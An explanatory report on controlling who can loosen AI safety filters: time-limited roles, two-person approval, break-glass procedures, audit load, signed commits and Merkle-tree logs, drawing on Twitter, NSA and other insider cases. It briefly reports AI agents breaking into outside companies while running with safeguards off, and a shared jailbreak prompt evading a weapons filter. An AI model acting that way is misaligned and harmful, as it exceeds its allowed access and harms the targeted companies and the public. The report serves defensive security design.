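1. Maya is on a list of people eligible for the role of exemption editor. The role lets her change exemptions and nothing else, and she uses her own account.
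2. She logs in with a password and a physical security key. The key responds only to the real site's address, so a fake login page can't use it.
3. She asks for the role for two hours and cites the customer's support ticket. Until the system grants the request, she can't open the tool.
4. She can narrow an exemption alone. If she widens one, the tool holds the change until a safety specialist approves it.
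5. The system records what she views and changes, and sends the record to storage that she can't edit.
6. The role lapses after two hours. Every few months the company also removes people who no longer use the role from the list, and it removes anyone who leaves or changes jobs immediately.

Anthropic's rule for its model weights already includes several of these steps, so the company could apply them to filters without inventing anything.

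Time limits on a role help most against account thieves. If 40 engineers hold a role permanently, a thief can use it through a stolen account at any hour, for a total of 6,720 account-hours of exposure a week. If each engineer holds the role for two hours a week, the exposure falls to 80 account-hours, or about 1% of that. Time limits help much less against a dishonest engineer, who can request the role at any time and cite a plausible ticket, so the main protection against insiders is Step 4.

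Step 6 is probably the easiest to neglect, because an unused permission causes no trouble until somebody misuses it.

### Who can edit the settings at each level

A business that builds a chatbot on another company's model adds its own staff to the people who can weaken the safeguards.

| Level | Who has access | What they can loosen |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Engineers, safety staff and administrators of internal tools | The developer's classifiers, thresholds and exemptions, and the system prompts of its own products |
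| Cloud host | The host's engineers and administrators | Any filters the host adds |
| Business customer | Developers of the customer's product | That product's system prompt and feature flags, and any filters the host lets customers adjust |
| Customer's administrators | Whoever runs the customer's account | The list of who holds each role, and which teams use an exemption |

A request may have to pass filters at several levels, so loosening one doesn't remove the rest. But an approval rule at one level binds only the staff at that level.

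Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that gives businesses access to AI models, lets customers adjust its default content filters within limits, but has required them to apply to Microsoft before switching the filters off. This adds an outside check, but Microsoft's approval covers the business, which still has to decide which of its employees may use the permission.

On Bedrock, customers set up their own filters, which Amazon calls guardrails. The customer's administrators decide who may edit or delete a guardrail, and they can have the system reject any request that doesn't use a particular one. This stops a developer from leaving the guardrail out, but an administrator who can edit both the guardrail and the access rules could still weaken the guardrail or remove the requirement to use it. A customer that wants two people to approve each change could keep its guardrails in files that a second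 person reviews, and let only the deployment software apply changes. This works only if nobody can restore their own editing rights alone.

### Staff access inside AI companies

Outsiders know little about how many employees at an AI company can edit a live system prompt. The xAI incidents of 2025 showed that at least one person could do so without the required review, but not how many others could.

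More is publicly known about models with reduced safeguards, which developers keep partly to test capabilities. For example, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic used a version of Claude Mythos Preview without the usual safeguards in a trial of how much the model helped people with virology.

Companies have also run models without their usual safeguards in tests that went wrong. *"We can't trust them completely"* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic said its models hacked three companies while running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions. No rogue employee caused either incident, but an employee who wanted to misuse an unfiltered model would find the same conditions useful,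 particularly the missing monitoring. A test may require a company to turn off the filters, but it rarely requires the company to stop recording who uses the model and for what purpose.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes tiers of staff access to the most advanced internal systems, based on what each job needs and possibly on security clearance. Delaney and colleagues want companies to report how many employees and contractors are in each tier, how many can use versions with reduced safeguards, and which operations need more than one person's authorization. They would have companies send most of this to regulators in confidence, because details of the defenses could help a malicious insider. That concern is reasonable for monitoring methods, but companies could probably publish the totals, because it is harder to see how a spy would benefit from learning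 that 60 people, rather than 600, can switch off a filter.

Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which excludes sophisticated insiders from the scope of the company's current security standard because stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". An employee working with a foreign intelligence service would be one such insider. Social media companies have faced this kind of insider for longer than AI companies have, and court records describe one case in detail.

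### Insiders at Twitter, Reddit and Meta

In the simplest case, a customer support worker at Twitter deactivated Donald Trump's personal account for 11 minutes on November 2, 2017. Fortune's *A Twitter Employee ‘Inadvertently Deactivated’ Trump’s Account on Last Day at Work* (2017) reports that Twitter first called this an inadvertent result of human error, then said the worker had done it on their last day. Security Today's *Trump Account Deactivation Raises Twitter Security Questions* (2017) adds that the company later identified the worker as an outside contractor. These statements leave it unclear whether the worker meant to do it.

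Support staff need to be able to deactivate accounts, so removing the permission altogether would have been impractical. Twitter could have required a second person's approval to deactivate accounts where a mistake would be serious, or moved departing workers off the live tools before their final shift. WSVN's *Trump's brief Twitter outage prompts cheers, concerns* (2017) reports that Twitter told reporters it had "implemented safeguards" but wouldn't describe them.

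The Saudi case did far more harm without anyone having to change a setting. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the site running. Both could look up users' email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses with an internal tool called Profile Viewer. Prosecutors accused both men of using their access on behalf of Saudi Arabia, and a jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. Alzabarah left the United States the day after Twitter confronted him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, so the claims about him remain allegations.

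Twitter gave managers like Abouammo the tool so that they could assess complaints and requests to verify accounts, but Alzabarah's job gave him no reason to look at individual users. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access, left over from an earlier arrangement. A regular check for unneeded access would have removed Alzabarah's but probably not Abouammo's.

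Alzabarah and Abouammo also used the tool differently. In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement, FBI agent Wu alleges that Alzabarah viewed no private user data for almost three months, then viewed the data of more than 6,000 users between May and November 2015, including about 5,726 in June alone, or roughly 190 a day. An alarm set at 20 users a day would have gone off almost at once. Abouammo repeatedly looked up a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family and, at least once, another critic, which no alarm based on volume would detect.

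Requiring a ticket might not have stopped Abouammo either. The Saudi official who was paying him had complained to Twitter that the second critic was impersonating a member of the royal family. The official forwarded Twitter's reply to Abouammo on February 3, 2015, and Abouammo looked up the critic's email address four days later. The person paying the bribe could therefore also supply a genuine reason for the search. The same trick could work with safety filters if a customer applies for an exemption and an accomplice on the staff handles the application. A company can make this harder by having someone else assign applications and by checking that the employee who opens a record is the one assigned to it.

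Abouammo received a watch that he valued at $42,000 and large payments through a Lebanese bank account (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced To 42 Months In Federal Prison*). A court later reduced his sentence to time served. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had brought one charge, over a false invoice, in the wrong place (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, 2026). Users may have fared much worse. *Justices to hear argument on whether a crime's "contemplated effects" can expand* (Collins, 2026) describes a Red Cross worker who posted satire about the Saudi government. After someone disclosed his information, Saudi Arabia apparently detained and tortured him.

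The case also suggests that a two-person rule can fail if the requester chooses the approver. One foreign government allegedly recruited two employees of the same company, and Alzabarah's searches began the day before Abouammo resigned. If the tool had enforced such a rule, a government that could recruit two people might have satisfied it. Choosing the approver at random from another department would have helped more.

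Twitter's written policies already barred both men from looking up private data without a business reason, but the tool didn't enforce the policies. According to Wu's statement, Twitter has restricted such access since December 2015 to people whose duties require it.

In 2016 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, edited users' comments that insulted him and left the altered text under their names. A chief executive has no routine need to rewrite what users post, so the obvious remedy is to remove the permission from his account. Requiring a colleague's approval would have been a weaker safeguard, because any colleague would have worked for him. False attribution would be just as damaging with safety settings. If an executive could edit a prompt while the record still named the engineer who had edited it before, investigators would question the wrong person.

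Meta staff have misused an internal tool for restoring access to accounts. As with Twitter's support tools, the company can't abolish it, because users get locked out. It can tie each recovery to a case that the user opened, and send a notice to the account's old contact details before handing over control. Notifying the affected person takes little effort and doesn't depend on a colleague's vigilance. Safety exemptions have no equivalent check, because the customer who gains one has no reason to complain and the people it endangers don't know about it. The closest substitute is an automatic notice to the safety team.

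### Outsiders with an employee's login

In July 2020, outside hackers got into Twitter's support tools by telephoning employees, pretending to be from the company's IT department, and sending them to a fake login page. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) reports that some of the first employees they fooled had no access to the account tools, but the hackers used those logins to read about Twitter's internal processes and learn which other employees to call. With the second set of logins, they targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of 7.

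Twitter required a second login step, but the hackers got past it. As soon as an employee typed a password into the fake page, the hackers entered it on the real one, which sent the employee a request to confirm the login. Some employees confirmed. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates several of the cryptocurrency companies involved, investigated the hack. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020) summarizes the department's findings: the hackers fooled four employees and stole over $118,000 in bitcoin from the public, and Twitter had inadequate access controls and monitoring and no chief information security officer.

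An admin tool's log may look the same whether an employee or a thief is using the account, but the remedies differ. A more secure login does not stop an employee who has taken a bribe, and if hackers deceive an employee by phone, they can still call another after the first is dismissed. The table applies four controls to the Twitter cases.

| Control | Departing contractor | Abouammo | Alzabarah | July 2020 hackers |
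|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unneeded rights | Only if done before the last shift | No, his job came with the tool | Yes | Partly, with fewer employees worth calling |
| Security keys tied to the real site | No | No | No | Yes, against the fake page |
| Alarm on unusual volume | No | No | Yes | Probably, though after the first few accounts |
| A second approver | Yes | Only if the approver questioned the search | Yes, unless the approver was an accomplice | Only if the hackers couldn't log in as the approver |

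The measure in the bottom row does best, but it would also be the most burdensome to apply to every lookup, and support staff handle too many routine requests for that to be practical. The hackers might also have been able to get around it by approving their own requests, since they had several employees' logins.

Trump's account escaped the 2020 Twitter attack. Trusted Reviews' *How Donald Trump escaped the attack that brought Twitter to its knees* quotes a New York Times report that the account had extra protection "after past incidents", and Fortune (2020) reports that Twitter gave such protection to certain VIP accounts. This is some evidence that the protection worked, although the hackers may never have tried his account. But they took over the accounts of Joe Biden, Barack Obama and Elon Musk, so Twitter hadn't secured the same powerful actions on those accounts. An AI company could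 make the same mistake by locking its best-known filter after an incident but leaving permission to edit similar filters unchanged.

Twitter sharply cut internal access after the hack and warned that it would be slower to answer support requests, handle reported posts and review developers' applications. Companies tend to grant broad access because each restriction slows someone's work.

Accounts differ on whether Twitter's fixes lasted. In July 2020 the company said that it strictly limited access to its support tools and regularly audited permissions. Two years later its former security chief, Peiter Zatko, told Congress that roughly half of the employees were engineers with wide access to the company's systems, and that those systems often kept no log of who looked at what (The Record's *Twitter whistleblower testifies to Congress, calls for tech regulation reforms*). S&P Global reports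 that Twitter called his claims "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies". Both sides could be partly right, because tight control of the support tools would do little to stop engineers who could reach the same data another way.

### The NSA's two-person rule

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents. The agency responded with 40 measures called Secure-the-Net. The breach gave it strong reason to complete them all, but in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34.

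The Defense Department's inspector general then examined seven NSA measures on privileged access and visited four sites. The audit report, *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), was secret until the government released a redacted version, which FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) summarized.

| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| New system of tiers for administrators | Carried out |
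| Count of administrators, and removal of unneeded access | Carried out |
| Two-person control of data centers and machine rooms | Partly carried out |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly carried out |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effectively carried out |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effectively carried out |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effectively carried out |

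The two-person measure covered entry to equipment rooms. Auditors found that staff followed consistent procedures for authorizing entry, but that server racks inside were unlocked at three of the four sites. The agency had no guidance on managing the keys. The measure also didn't cover what an administrator could do remotely over the network. The login and monitoring measures were supposed to cover that, but they were incomplete too.

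An AI company leaves the same kind of gap if it protects the threshold file but not the web console. The auditors found the NSA's gap partly by trying to open the racks. A company could similarly have an employee try each month to loosen a dummy filter alone, using every tool that can access it.

The NSA failed to reduce its number of privileged users for a more basic reason, which is that it didn't know how many it had. Officials had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which they could no longer produce. They took privileged access away from a group of users and made them reapply with a justification. This was a sensible way to find out who needed access, but Department of Defense Office of Inspector General auditors found that the agency treated the resulting number as a reduction when it was a starting point, and that the number then kept rising. Much the same happened with the people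 allowed to move data on removable media, and the agency's list of them had become corrupted in the months before the breach.

NSA managers said they had acted quickly in an emergency and considered the progress "a good news story". They also pointed out that no measure can remove all risk from insiders. The auditors accepted that the situation had been urgent, but replied that the agency still needed a plan that defined what would count as completing the work.

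The audit measured how fully the NSA carried out its rules, so it can't establish whether the two-person rule prevented any leaks. But if an agency with the NSA's budget and motivation reported partly completed measures as complete, outsiders can learn very little from an AI company's statement that it has "added checks". xAI made roughly that promise in 2025. A more useful statement would include how many people could loosen a filter alone before the change and how many can now.

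### What monitoring costs

Session records and alarms monitor employees, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Critics argue that this breeds resentment, which is one of the motives for insider attacks. Monitoring can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. An employee who types a password into a fake login page should report it within minutes, but will be slower to do so at a company that treats every lapse as a possible betrayal.

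Suppose 2,000 employees have privileged access and 2 of them are misusing it. A monitoring system catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of honest employees each month, so in a typical month it flags about 20 honest people and 2 dishonest ones. If managers confront all 22 as suspects, they will insult about ten honest colleagues for every culprit they find. Most of the honest ones can answer in a minute if someone instead asks for the ticket behind the unusual lookup.

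The objection is strongest against broad surveillance of employees' messages, web browsing or private lives, and much weaker against recording what happens inside one dangerous tool. Bank tellers expect the bank to record their transactions, and the record protects an honest teller when money goes missing. A record of tool use protects an engineer in the same way when a hacker uses their login to weaken a filter, at least if the record also includes the device and location behind the login.

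Preventive controls also reduce the need for monitoring. If Alzabarah had lost his leftover access, nobody would have had to monitor his use of it. The same goes for any engineer who can no longer edit thresholds. A company worried about trust could start by removing unneeded rights, then require a second approver for the few actions that loosen protection against severe harm, and reserve detailed logging for the privileged access that remains.

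Some employees need protection more than suspicion. A foreign government may threaten an engineer's relatives instead of offering money, and the engineer may be desperate for a way out. Delaney and colleagues ask whether companies train staff to recognize coercion and give them a confidential way to report being targeted. A two-person rule also helps, because an engineer who can't loosen the filter alone can truthfully say so to the person making the threats.

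## Emergency access and the audit that follows

A rule that stops an engineer from editing a filter alone can also block an emergency fix at 3 a.m., when every approver is asleep. Companies usually deal with this through break-glass access, which skips normal approval in an emergency and is audited afterwards. According to *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*, the name comes from breaking the glass to pull a fire alarm.

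Three other arrangements are easy to confuse with it:

| Arrangement | Who agrees before the change | How long it lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-glass access | Often nobody | Hours | The engineer on call lowers a threshold during an attack |
| Expedited review | A reviewer, sooner than usual | As long as any approved change | A safety specialist approves a new threshold within ten minutes |
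| Standing exemption | Someone, once, in advance | Months or years | A security firm works under weaker filters |
| Permanent administrator account | Nobody | Indefinitely | A platform administrator can edit any threshold on an ordinary day |

A break-glass account can look much like a permanent administrator account. Microsoft tells customers in its guidance on emergency accounts to give them the highest administrative role permanently. They differ from ordinary administrator accounts because the customer locks the login keys in a safe and the system alerts other administrators at every sign-in. If the alerts stop working, the company effectively has another ordinary administrator account with the highest role.

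### Optimistic access control

Most access systems refuse a request unless a rule allows it. In *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, Povey (1999) objected that such systems rarely account for the risks of refusing. He described an "optimistic" alternative, which treats each request as legitimate and relies on audit and recovery when one is not.

This works best when recovery is complete, as when a company restores a deleted file from a backup. It works less well for a threshold, because restoring the old value doesn't undo any harmful answers already given.

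Hospitals use optimistic access even though nobody can undo a breach of privacy. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, explains that medical care is too unpredictable for strict access rules, and that in a crisis having the information matters more than keeping it private. The greater risk is less obvious with a safety filter. Waiting for approval may be more dangerous than skipping it during an attack, but skipping approval is usually more dangerous when someone wants to switch a filter off.

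### When exceptions become routine

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined logs from a hospital record system where staff used exceptions so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. The log was also too large to audit. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study in Norway in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and about 45% of users did this.

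At that rate, an emergency entry in the log doesn't indicate that anything unusual happened. An auditor also has less time for each entry. Ten hours a month allows two hours for each of 5 emergency edits, but only 72 seconds for each of 500. Staff would soon learn that nobody asks about their emergency edits. Barrett and colleagues warn that without a culture of careful auditing, break-glass use can become routine and auditors can end up approving it without real scrutiny.

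Auditing even a sample of overrides can be too much work. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, which simulated a large hospital, found that auditing every override was unfeasible and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million access records in one week, counting ordinary access as well as emergencies. At a minute per record, reading 1% of them would keep about 17 people busy full-time. The paper proposes using software to explain as many records as possible and having people examine the rest. An AI company could similarly match each emergency edit to an incident that was open at the time, but a dishonest employee could cite a real incident, as Abouammo could have cited a real complaint at Twitter.

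It is better to have fewer emergencies. The American Medical Association advises health systems not to make clinicians break the glass for every patient who is an employee, only for those who request the restriction. An AI company that sent every spelling correction to a safety specialist would similarly push engineers toward the emergency route. Barrett and colleagues treat repeated break-glass use for the same task as a sign that the normal tools need a safe way to do it.

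AI companies change safety settings far less often than hospitals open records, so auditing every emergency edit should be practical. *How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) reports that staff get privileged access to Google's most critical services so rarely that a security team checks every case.

### A procedure for one emergency edit

Suppose Omar, the engineer on call, has to lower a filter's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 at 3 a.m. A sound procedure would have seven steps:

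1. Omar declares an emergency in the admin tool and links it to an open incident.
2. He logs in with a security key that works even if the company's usual login system is down.
3. The tool lets him change that filter's threshold, and nothing else, for two hours.
4. It immediately alerts the safety and security teams, who can cut off his access.
5. It records the old value, the new value and everything else he does, in storage he can't edit.
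6. By noon, someone either reverses the change or puts it through ordinary review.
7. Within a day, somebody who had no part in the incident decides whether the emergency was real and whether Omar did only what it required.

Step 3 protects the audit as well as the filter. If Omar instead opened a general-purpose command session, the log would show that he had opened it but reveal little about what he did there, as Barrett and colleagues note. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) describes a design for health records that writes the approved scope and duration of emergency access into a digitally signed token. The part of the system that releases the records then enforces those limits.

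A company could easily forget Step 6, because the problem seems to be over. But if Omar changed the live system directly, the approved configuration file still has the threshold at 0.50. The next routine deployment could restore that value while the attack is still under way. If no deployment happens, the unreviewed edit becomes permanent.

For Step 7, Google uses two kinds of audit. Teams often review their own break-glass events, for example at a weekly meeting. A central team looks for intruders across all teams, because an attacker who moves from team to team may leave only one or two odd actions in each. An edit that loosens a safety filter needs a reviewer from outside the editor's team, who can ask one of the editor's teammates to explain the technical details.

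Microsoft's advice conflicts with Step 3, because the emergency accounts it recommends have broad rights that never expire. These accounts are meant for lockouts, when the access system itself has failed. For example, a phone outage may stop every administrator from confirming a login, or a company that requires approval to activate any administrator's role may lose its last approver.

Even in an emergency, a Google employee who wants access to the company's most critical services needs a colleague's approval, and temporary membership in a privileged role typically lasts less than a day. One person can act alone only in a lockout, using keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the full session. An AI company could likewise give on-call engineers a narrow tool for changing thresholds and reserve a master key for lockouts. Barrett and colleagues would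 generally limit such a key to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running. In a network like Google's, they would also let it work only from a few physically secured rooms.

Microsoft lets customers assign emergency accounts to individual employees or leave them unassigned. Assigned accounts suit safety settings better because Step 7 depends on knowing who acted.

### Testing emergency access

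Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that a company that doesn't test these accounts may discover during a crisis that the logins have expired or that the alerts don't work. Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days and whenever the relevant staff change.

Cloudflare revised its emergency access after its outages in late 2025. The company protects its internal systems with its own security products, so a network failure could lock out the people who had to repair it. At the time, only a handful of employees could use the emergency ("break-glass") routes, and those routes gave them few tools. Cloudflare built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts. After exercises in small teams, it held a drill with more than 200 people on April 7, 2026.

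AI companies can easily create the same kind of dependence. If a company relies on its own model to check edits in its approval system, a fault in the model could block the edit that would fix it.

Cloudflare's main aim was to restore service quickly, which is a good reason to give more people emergency access. But for safety settings, each additional person is also someone an attacker could bribe or deceive. A company can reduce this conflict by letting many engineers tighten a filter in an emergency and far fewer loosen one. It can also test the audit by having an employee use emergency access when no incident is open and timing how long it takes someone to ask why.

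### Two cases at 3 a.m.

In the first case, attackers are sharing a prompt that gets past the weapons filter of the invented service with 10 million requests a day, and the service is giving about 200 harmful answers an hour. Lowering the filter's threshold to 0.30 would stop 80% of these answers, but the filter would then block 5% of harmless requests instead of 1%. Omar can reach an approver in about half an hour.

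If he waits half an hour, the service gives about 80 more harmful answers. If he acts at once, it wrongly blocks about 8,300 more harmless requests in that time. He should act at once if the attackers want help with weapons, but he should probably wait if they want hateful jokes.

In the second case, a caller says that a hospital's night staff use the assistant to check drug doses, and that since midnight it has refused every question about overdoses. The caller asks Omar to switch the filter off. He has three main options:

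| Option | What it loosens | Who should agree |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the classifier that was in use before midnight | Whatever the new version had tightened | Omar alone, if the company has authorized this in advance |
| Exempt the hospital from this one filter for four hours | One filter for one customer | Omar and a safety specialist |
| Switch the filter off for everyone | One filter for all users | The people who could approve it on an ordinary day |

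Restoring the old classifier is usually best, because people have already reviewed it. But if the midnight update closed a hole that attackers were using, restoring the old version would reopen it, so Omar needs a second person's agreement.

The caller may also be lying, like the hackers who phoned Twitter's employees in 2020. While Omar prepares the exemption, the specialist can call the hospital back on the number in the company's records. This might take ten minutes, and the hospital should use another source in the meantime, as it would if the assistant went offline. The company can tell the hospital at once that the assistant can't currently answer these questions.

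### Tightening alone, loosening together

One reason to let Omar tighten a filter alone, but not loosen one, is that a mistaken tightening is easier to notice and fix. Most of the users it blocks can ask again once the old threshold is restored. A dishonest employee also has more to gain from loosening a filter, and could invent an emergency to avoid review.

The main argument against the rule is that blocking people also does harm. Peisert and Bishop (2010) point out in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control* that too little access works like a denial-of-service attack on people trying to do their jobs. A nurse treating an overdose, for example, can't always wait until tomorrow for an answer. Google's tools let staff run certain safe commands alone but require approval for risky ones, such as shutting down a service. Shutting down a chatbot is the most extreme way to tighten its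 filters, so by Google's standard one person shouldn't be able to do it alone.

An edit that restricts a chatbot can also have a bad purpose. The February 2025 instruction for Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk restricted what the chatbot said, so its author could have described it as a precaution.

These objections are better reasons to limit what one person can tighten alone than to abandon the rule. Omar could be allowed to lower the thresholds of existing filters against severe harm, within a range the safety team has already tested on harmless requests, including medical ones. He would need a second person's approval to go below that range, write a new rule, edit the system prompt or shut down the service.

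Omar's permission to make changes should end after two hours for both kinds of edit, but the edits themselves should also expire differently. An exemption he and the specialist grant should end automatically, because people may otherwise forget about it. A tightened threshold should stay in place until someone confirms that the attack is over, with a deadline for that decision so that legitimate users aren't blocked for days.

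The rule is hardest to defend when the hospital is telling the truth, the old classifier is unsafe and no specialist answers the phone. A company can make this rare by having a second specialist on call. If each specialist independently answers within ten minutes 90% of the time, adding the second cuts the chance that nobody answers within ten minutes from 10% to 1%. A phone outage would make both unreachable, so they need another way to receive the request. For milder categories of harm, the company could let Omar grant a short exemption alone and have the safety team review it in the morning. For a filter against biological weapons, it should make him wait, even though the delay will sometimes hurt someone with a legitimate need.

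## Signed commits, provenance and tamper-evident logs

The audit after Omar's emergency edit works only if nobody has altered the record since. With an ordinary log, the auditor has to trust whoever runs it. Cryptography can replace some of that trust, but each tool verifies only a narrow claim.

| Question | What answers it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the change? | A digital signature | Whether a thief had the signer's key |
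| Did the right people approve it? | Signed approvals, checked against a signed policy | Whether the approvers read it |
| Is the history intact? | A tamper-evident log, in which people can detect later alteration or deletion | Whether every edit reached the log |
| Is this version what runs? | Provenance (verifiable evidence of who made a change, from what source and by what process) and checks on the running system | Whether the version is any good |

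### What a signed commit proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. Changing a threshold in the file from 0.50 to 0.70 produces a completely different hash. If the function is secure, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash.

Git, a version-control system, identifies each commit by a hash. Each commit contains the previous commit's hash and a hash covering all the files. If someone alters a threshold in an old commit, that commit's hash changes, and they have to rewrite every later commit to match. Anyone with an earlier copy can then see the difference.

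A hash doesn't identify who made a change. In March 2021, someone pushed two malicious commits to the PHP programming language's own server under the names of two of its maintainers. Digital signatures are meant to prevent such impersonation. A developer signs a commit with a private key that she keeps secret, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature fits that exact commit. Anthropic requires signed commits in its most sensitive repositories and verifies signatures when it builds software. It also requires the outside companies that host its models to have integrity checks and multi-party code review.

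A valid signature from Alice's key proves only that someone with that key signed the commit. It proves even less for edits made in GitHub's web interface, because GitHub signs those itself, according to a 2021 version of GitHub's *About commit signature verification*. Attackers who took over the GitHub account of a contributor to Top.gg, a directory of chatbots, added a malicious commit through the web interface and apparently never needed the contributor's key. A signature also comes from the person who commits the change, so if Bob commits an edit that names Alice as its author, his signature doesn't show that she agreed to it.

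A signature also doesn't show that a commit is the current one. A branch is a pointer to its latest commit, and Git doesn't sign the pointer. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains that a hostile server can point the branch back to an older commit whose signature is still valid. Rolling back a safety filter's configuration this way could reintroduce a flaw the company had already fixed.

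Version labels, called tags, have the same weakness. In March 2025 an attacker with a leaked access token redirected almost every tag of a tool used by about 23,000 repositories to one malicious commit. A company that selects its safety classifier by a label such as "v2" could suffer the same attack, so it should select the classifier by hash instead.

### From linked records to a Merkle tree

Scientists have long proved the date of an idea by writing it in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a digital equivalent, since electronic files can be altered without a trace. In one of their schemes, a service issues numbered certificates, each with details of the previous request and a hash that links it to all the earlier ones. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert it into a chain whose later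 certificates its customers already hold.

A company could link its log of safety edits in the same way, but checking a long chain is slow. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated that proving one event's place in a chain of 80 million events might take 800 megabytes of data, whereas their tree-based log needed 3 kilobytes.

They built on the Merkle tree, an older structure. Suppose a log contains eight edits. The software hashes each edit, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until only one hash, the root, is left:

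```
                  root
             /            \
         h1234            h5678
         /   \            /   \
      h12     h34      h56     h78
      / \     / \      / \     / \
     h1 h2   h3 h4    h5 h6   h7 h8
```

Here h6 is the hash of edit 6, and h56 is the hash of h5 and h6 joined together. Changing any edit changes every hash above it, so the root summarizes the whole log. The company signs the root and gives it to auditors.

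Suppose a regulator wants proof that the log includes edit 6, which raised the weapons threshold. The company supplies the edit and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. The regulator then does four calculations:

1. Hash edit 6 to get h6.
2. Join h5 and h6, and hash them to get h56.
3. Join h56 and h78, and hash them to get h5678.
4. Join h1234 and h5678, and hash them to get the root.

If the result matches the signed root, edit 6 is in the log. The regulator doesn't need to see the other seven edits. Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of edits it can store but adds only one hash to the proof. Eight edits take three levels, so the proof needs three hashes. Twenty levels can store 1,048,576 edits, so a proof for a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at the common size of 32 bytes each.

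A dishonest company could still build a valid tree from a false history. Crosby and Wallach's main advance was an efficient way to catch this, now usually called a consistency proof. Suppose an auditor saved the root on Monday, when the log had six edits and the root was the hash of h1234 and h56. By Friday the log has eight edits, and the company sends the auditor h1234, h56 and h78. The auditor recalculates Monday's root from the first two hashes and Friday's root from all three.

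Now suppose that on Wednesday the platform administrator rewrote edit 3 to hide an exemption she had given a friend. Her change altered h3, h34, h1234 and Friday's root. If the company sends the old h1234, the auditor gets the right result for Monday but not for Friday, and sending the new one does the reverse. No value works for both unless someone can break the hash function. For a log of a million edits, this proof takes at most 21 hashes.

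The same kind of tree underlies Certificate Transparency, a system for policing the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) explains that issuers add certificates to public logs, where domain owners can look for any they never requested. The logs make false certificates detectable but don't prevent them. The plan is for browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log.

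A Merkle tree can reveal that someone removed an entry from the log, but not that a change was never logged. If an engineer changes a safety threshold with a tool that bypasses the log, the log will still pass its integrity checks. The company can keep such changes from taking effect by having its servers reject any safety setting that arrives without proof that the log includes it.

A log's operator can also show different histories to different people, each with valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues therefore still treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare the roots they receive, or that the operator publish each root where everyone will see the same one. At least one auditor must be honest. A company that sends its roots only to its own audit staff gets much less protection than one that also sends them to an outside body.

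### Recording approvals and policy

An intact history of edits doesn't show whether the right people approved them. GitHub stores its review rules in its own database, outside the repository. If an administrator briefly switches a rule off, the only record is in an audit log that GitHub also runs. Several projects try to put this evidence where other people can check it.

| Project | What it contributes |
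|---|---|
| in-toto | A standard format for signed statements about each step in making software |
| Sigstore | Signatures that connect finished software to an identity |
| SLSA provenance | A record of the source files and build process behind a version |
| gittuf | A signed log of who moved each branch, who approved the change and which policy applied |

SLSA added its requirements for source files, including two-person review, in November 2025. At the higher levels, the system that stores the files must also provide evidence of the controls it enforced on each update.

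gittuf does the most to record approvals. Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, designed it so that every developer's computer can check the rules independently. With gittuf, an edit to a threshold would go through these steps:

1. The repository's three owners adopt a policy that changes to the main branch need two of Alice, Bob and Carol. At least two owners must sign the policy, and any later version of it.
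2. Bob signs an approval that contains the branch's name, its state before the edit, and a hash of all the files after the edit.
3. Alice moves the branch to the new version and signs an entry in the log.
4. When colleagues fetch the change, their software checks it against the policy in force at the time.

Bob's approval specifies both the starting state and the exact result, so Alice can't use it for a threshold of 0.90 or reuse it months later to go back to 0.70 from a safer value. A single honest colleague can detect a violation, and a colleague with push permission can restore the last valid version.

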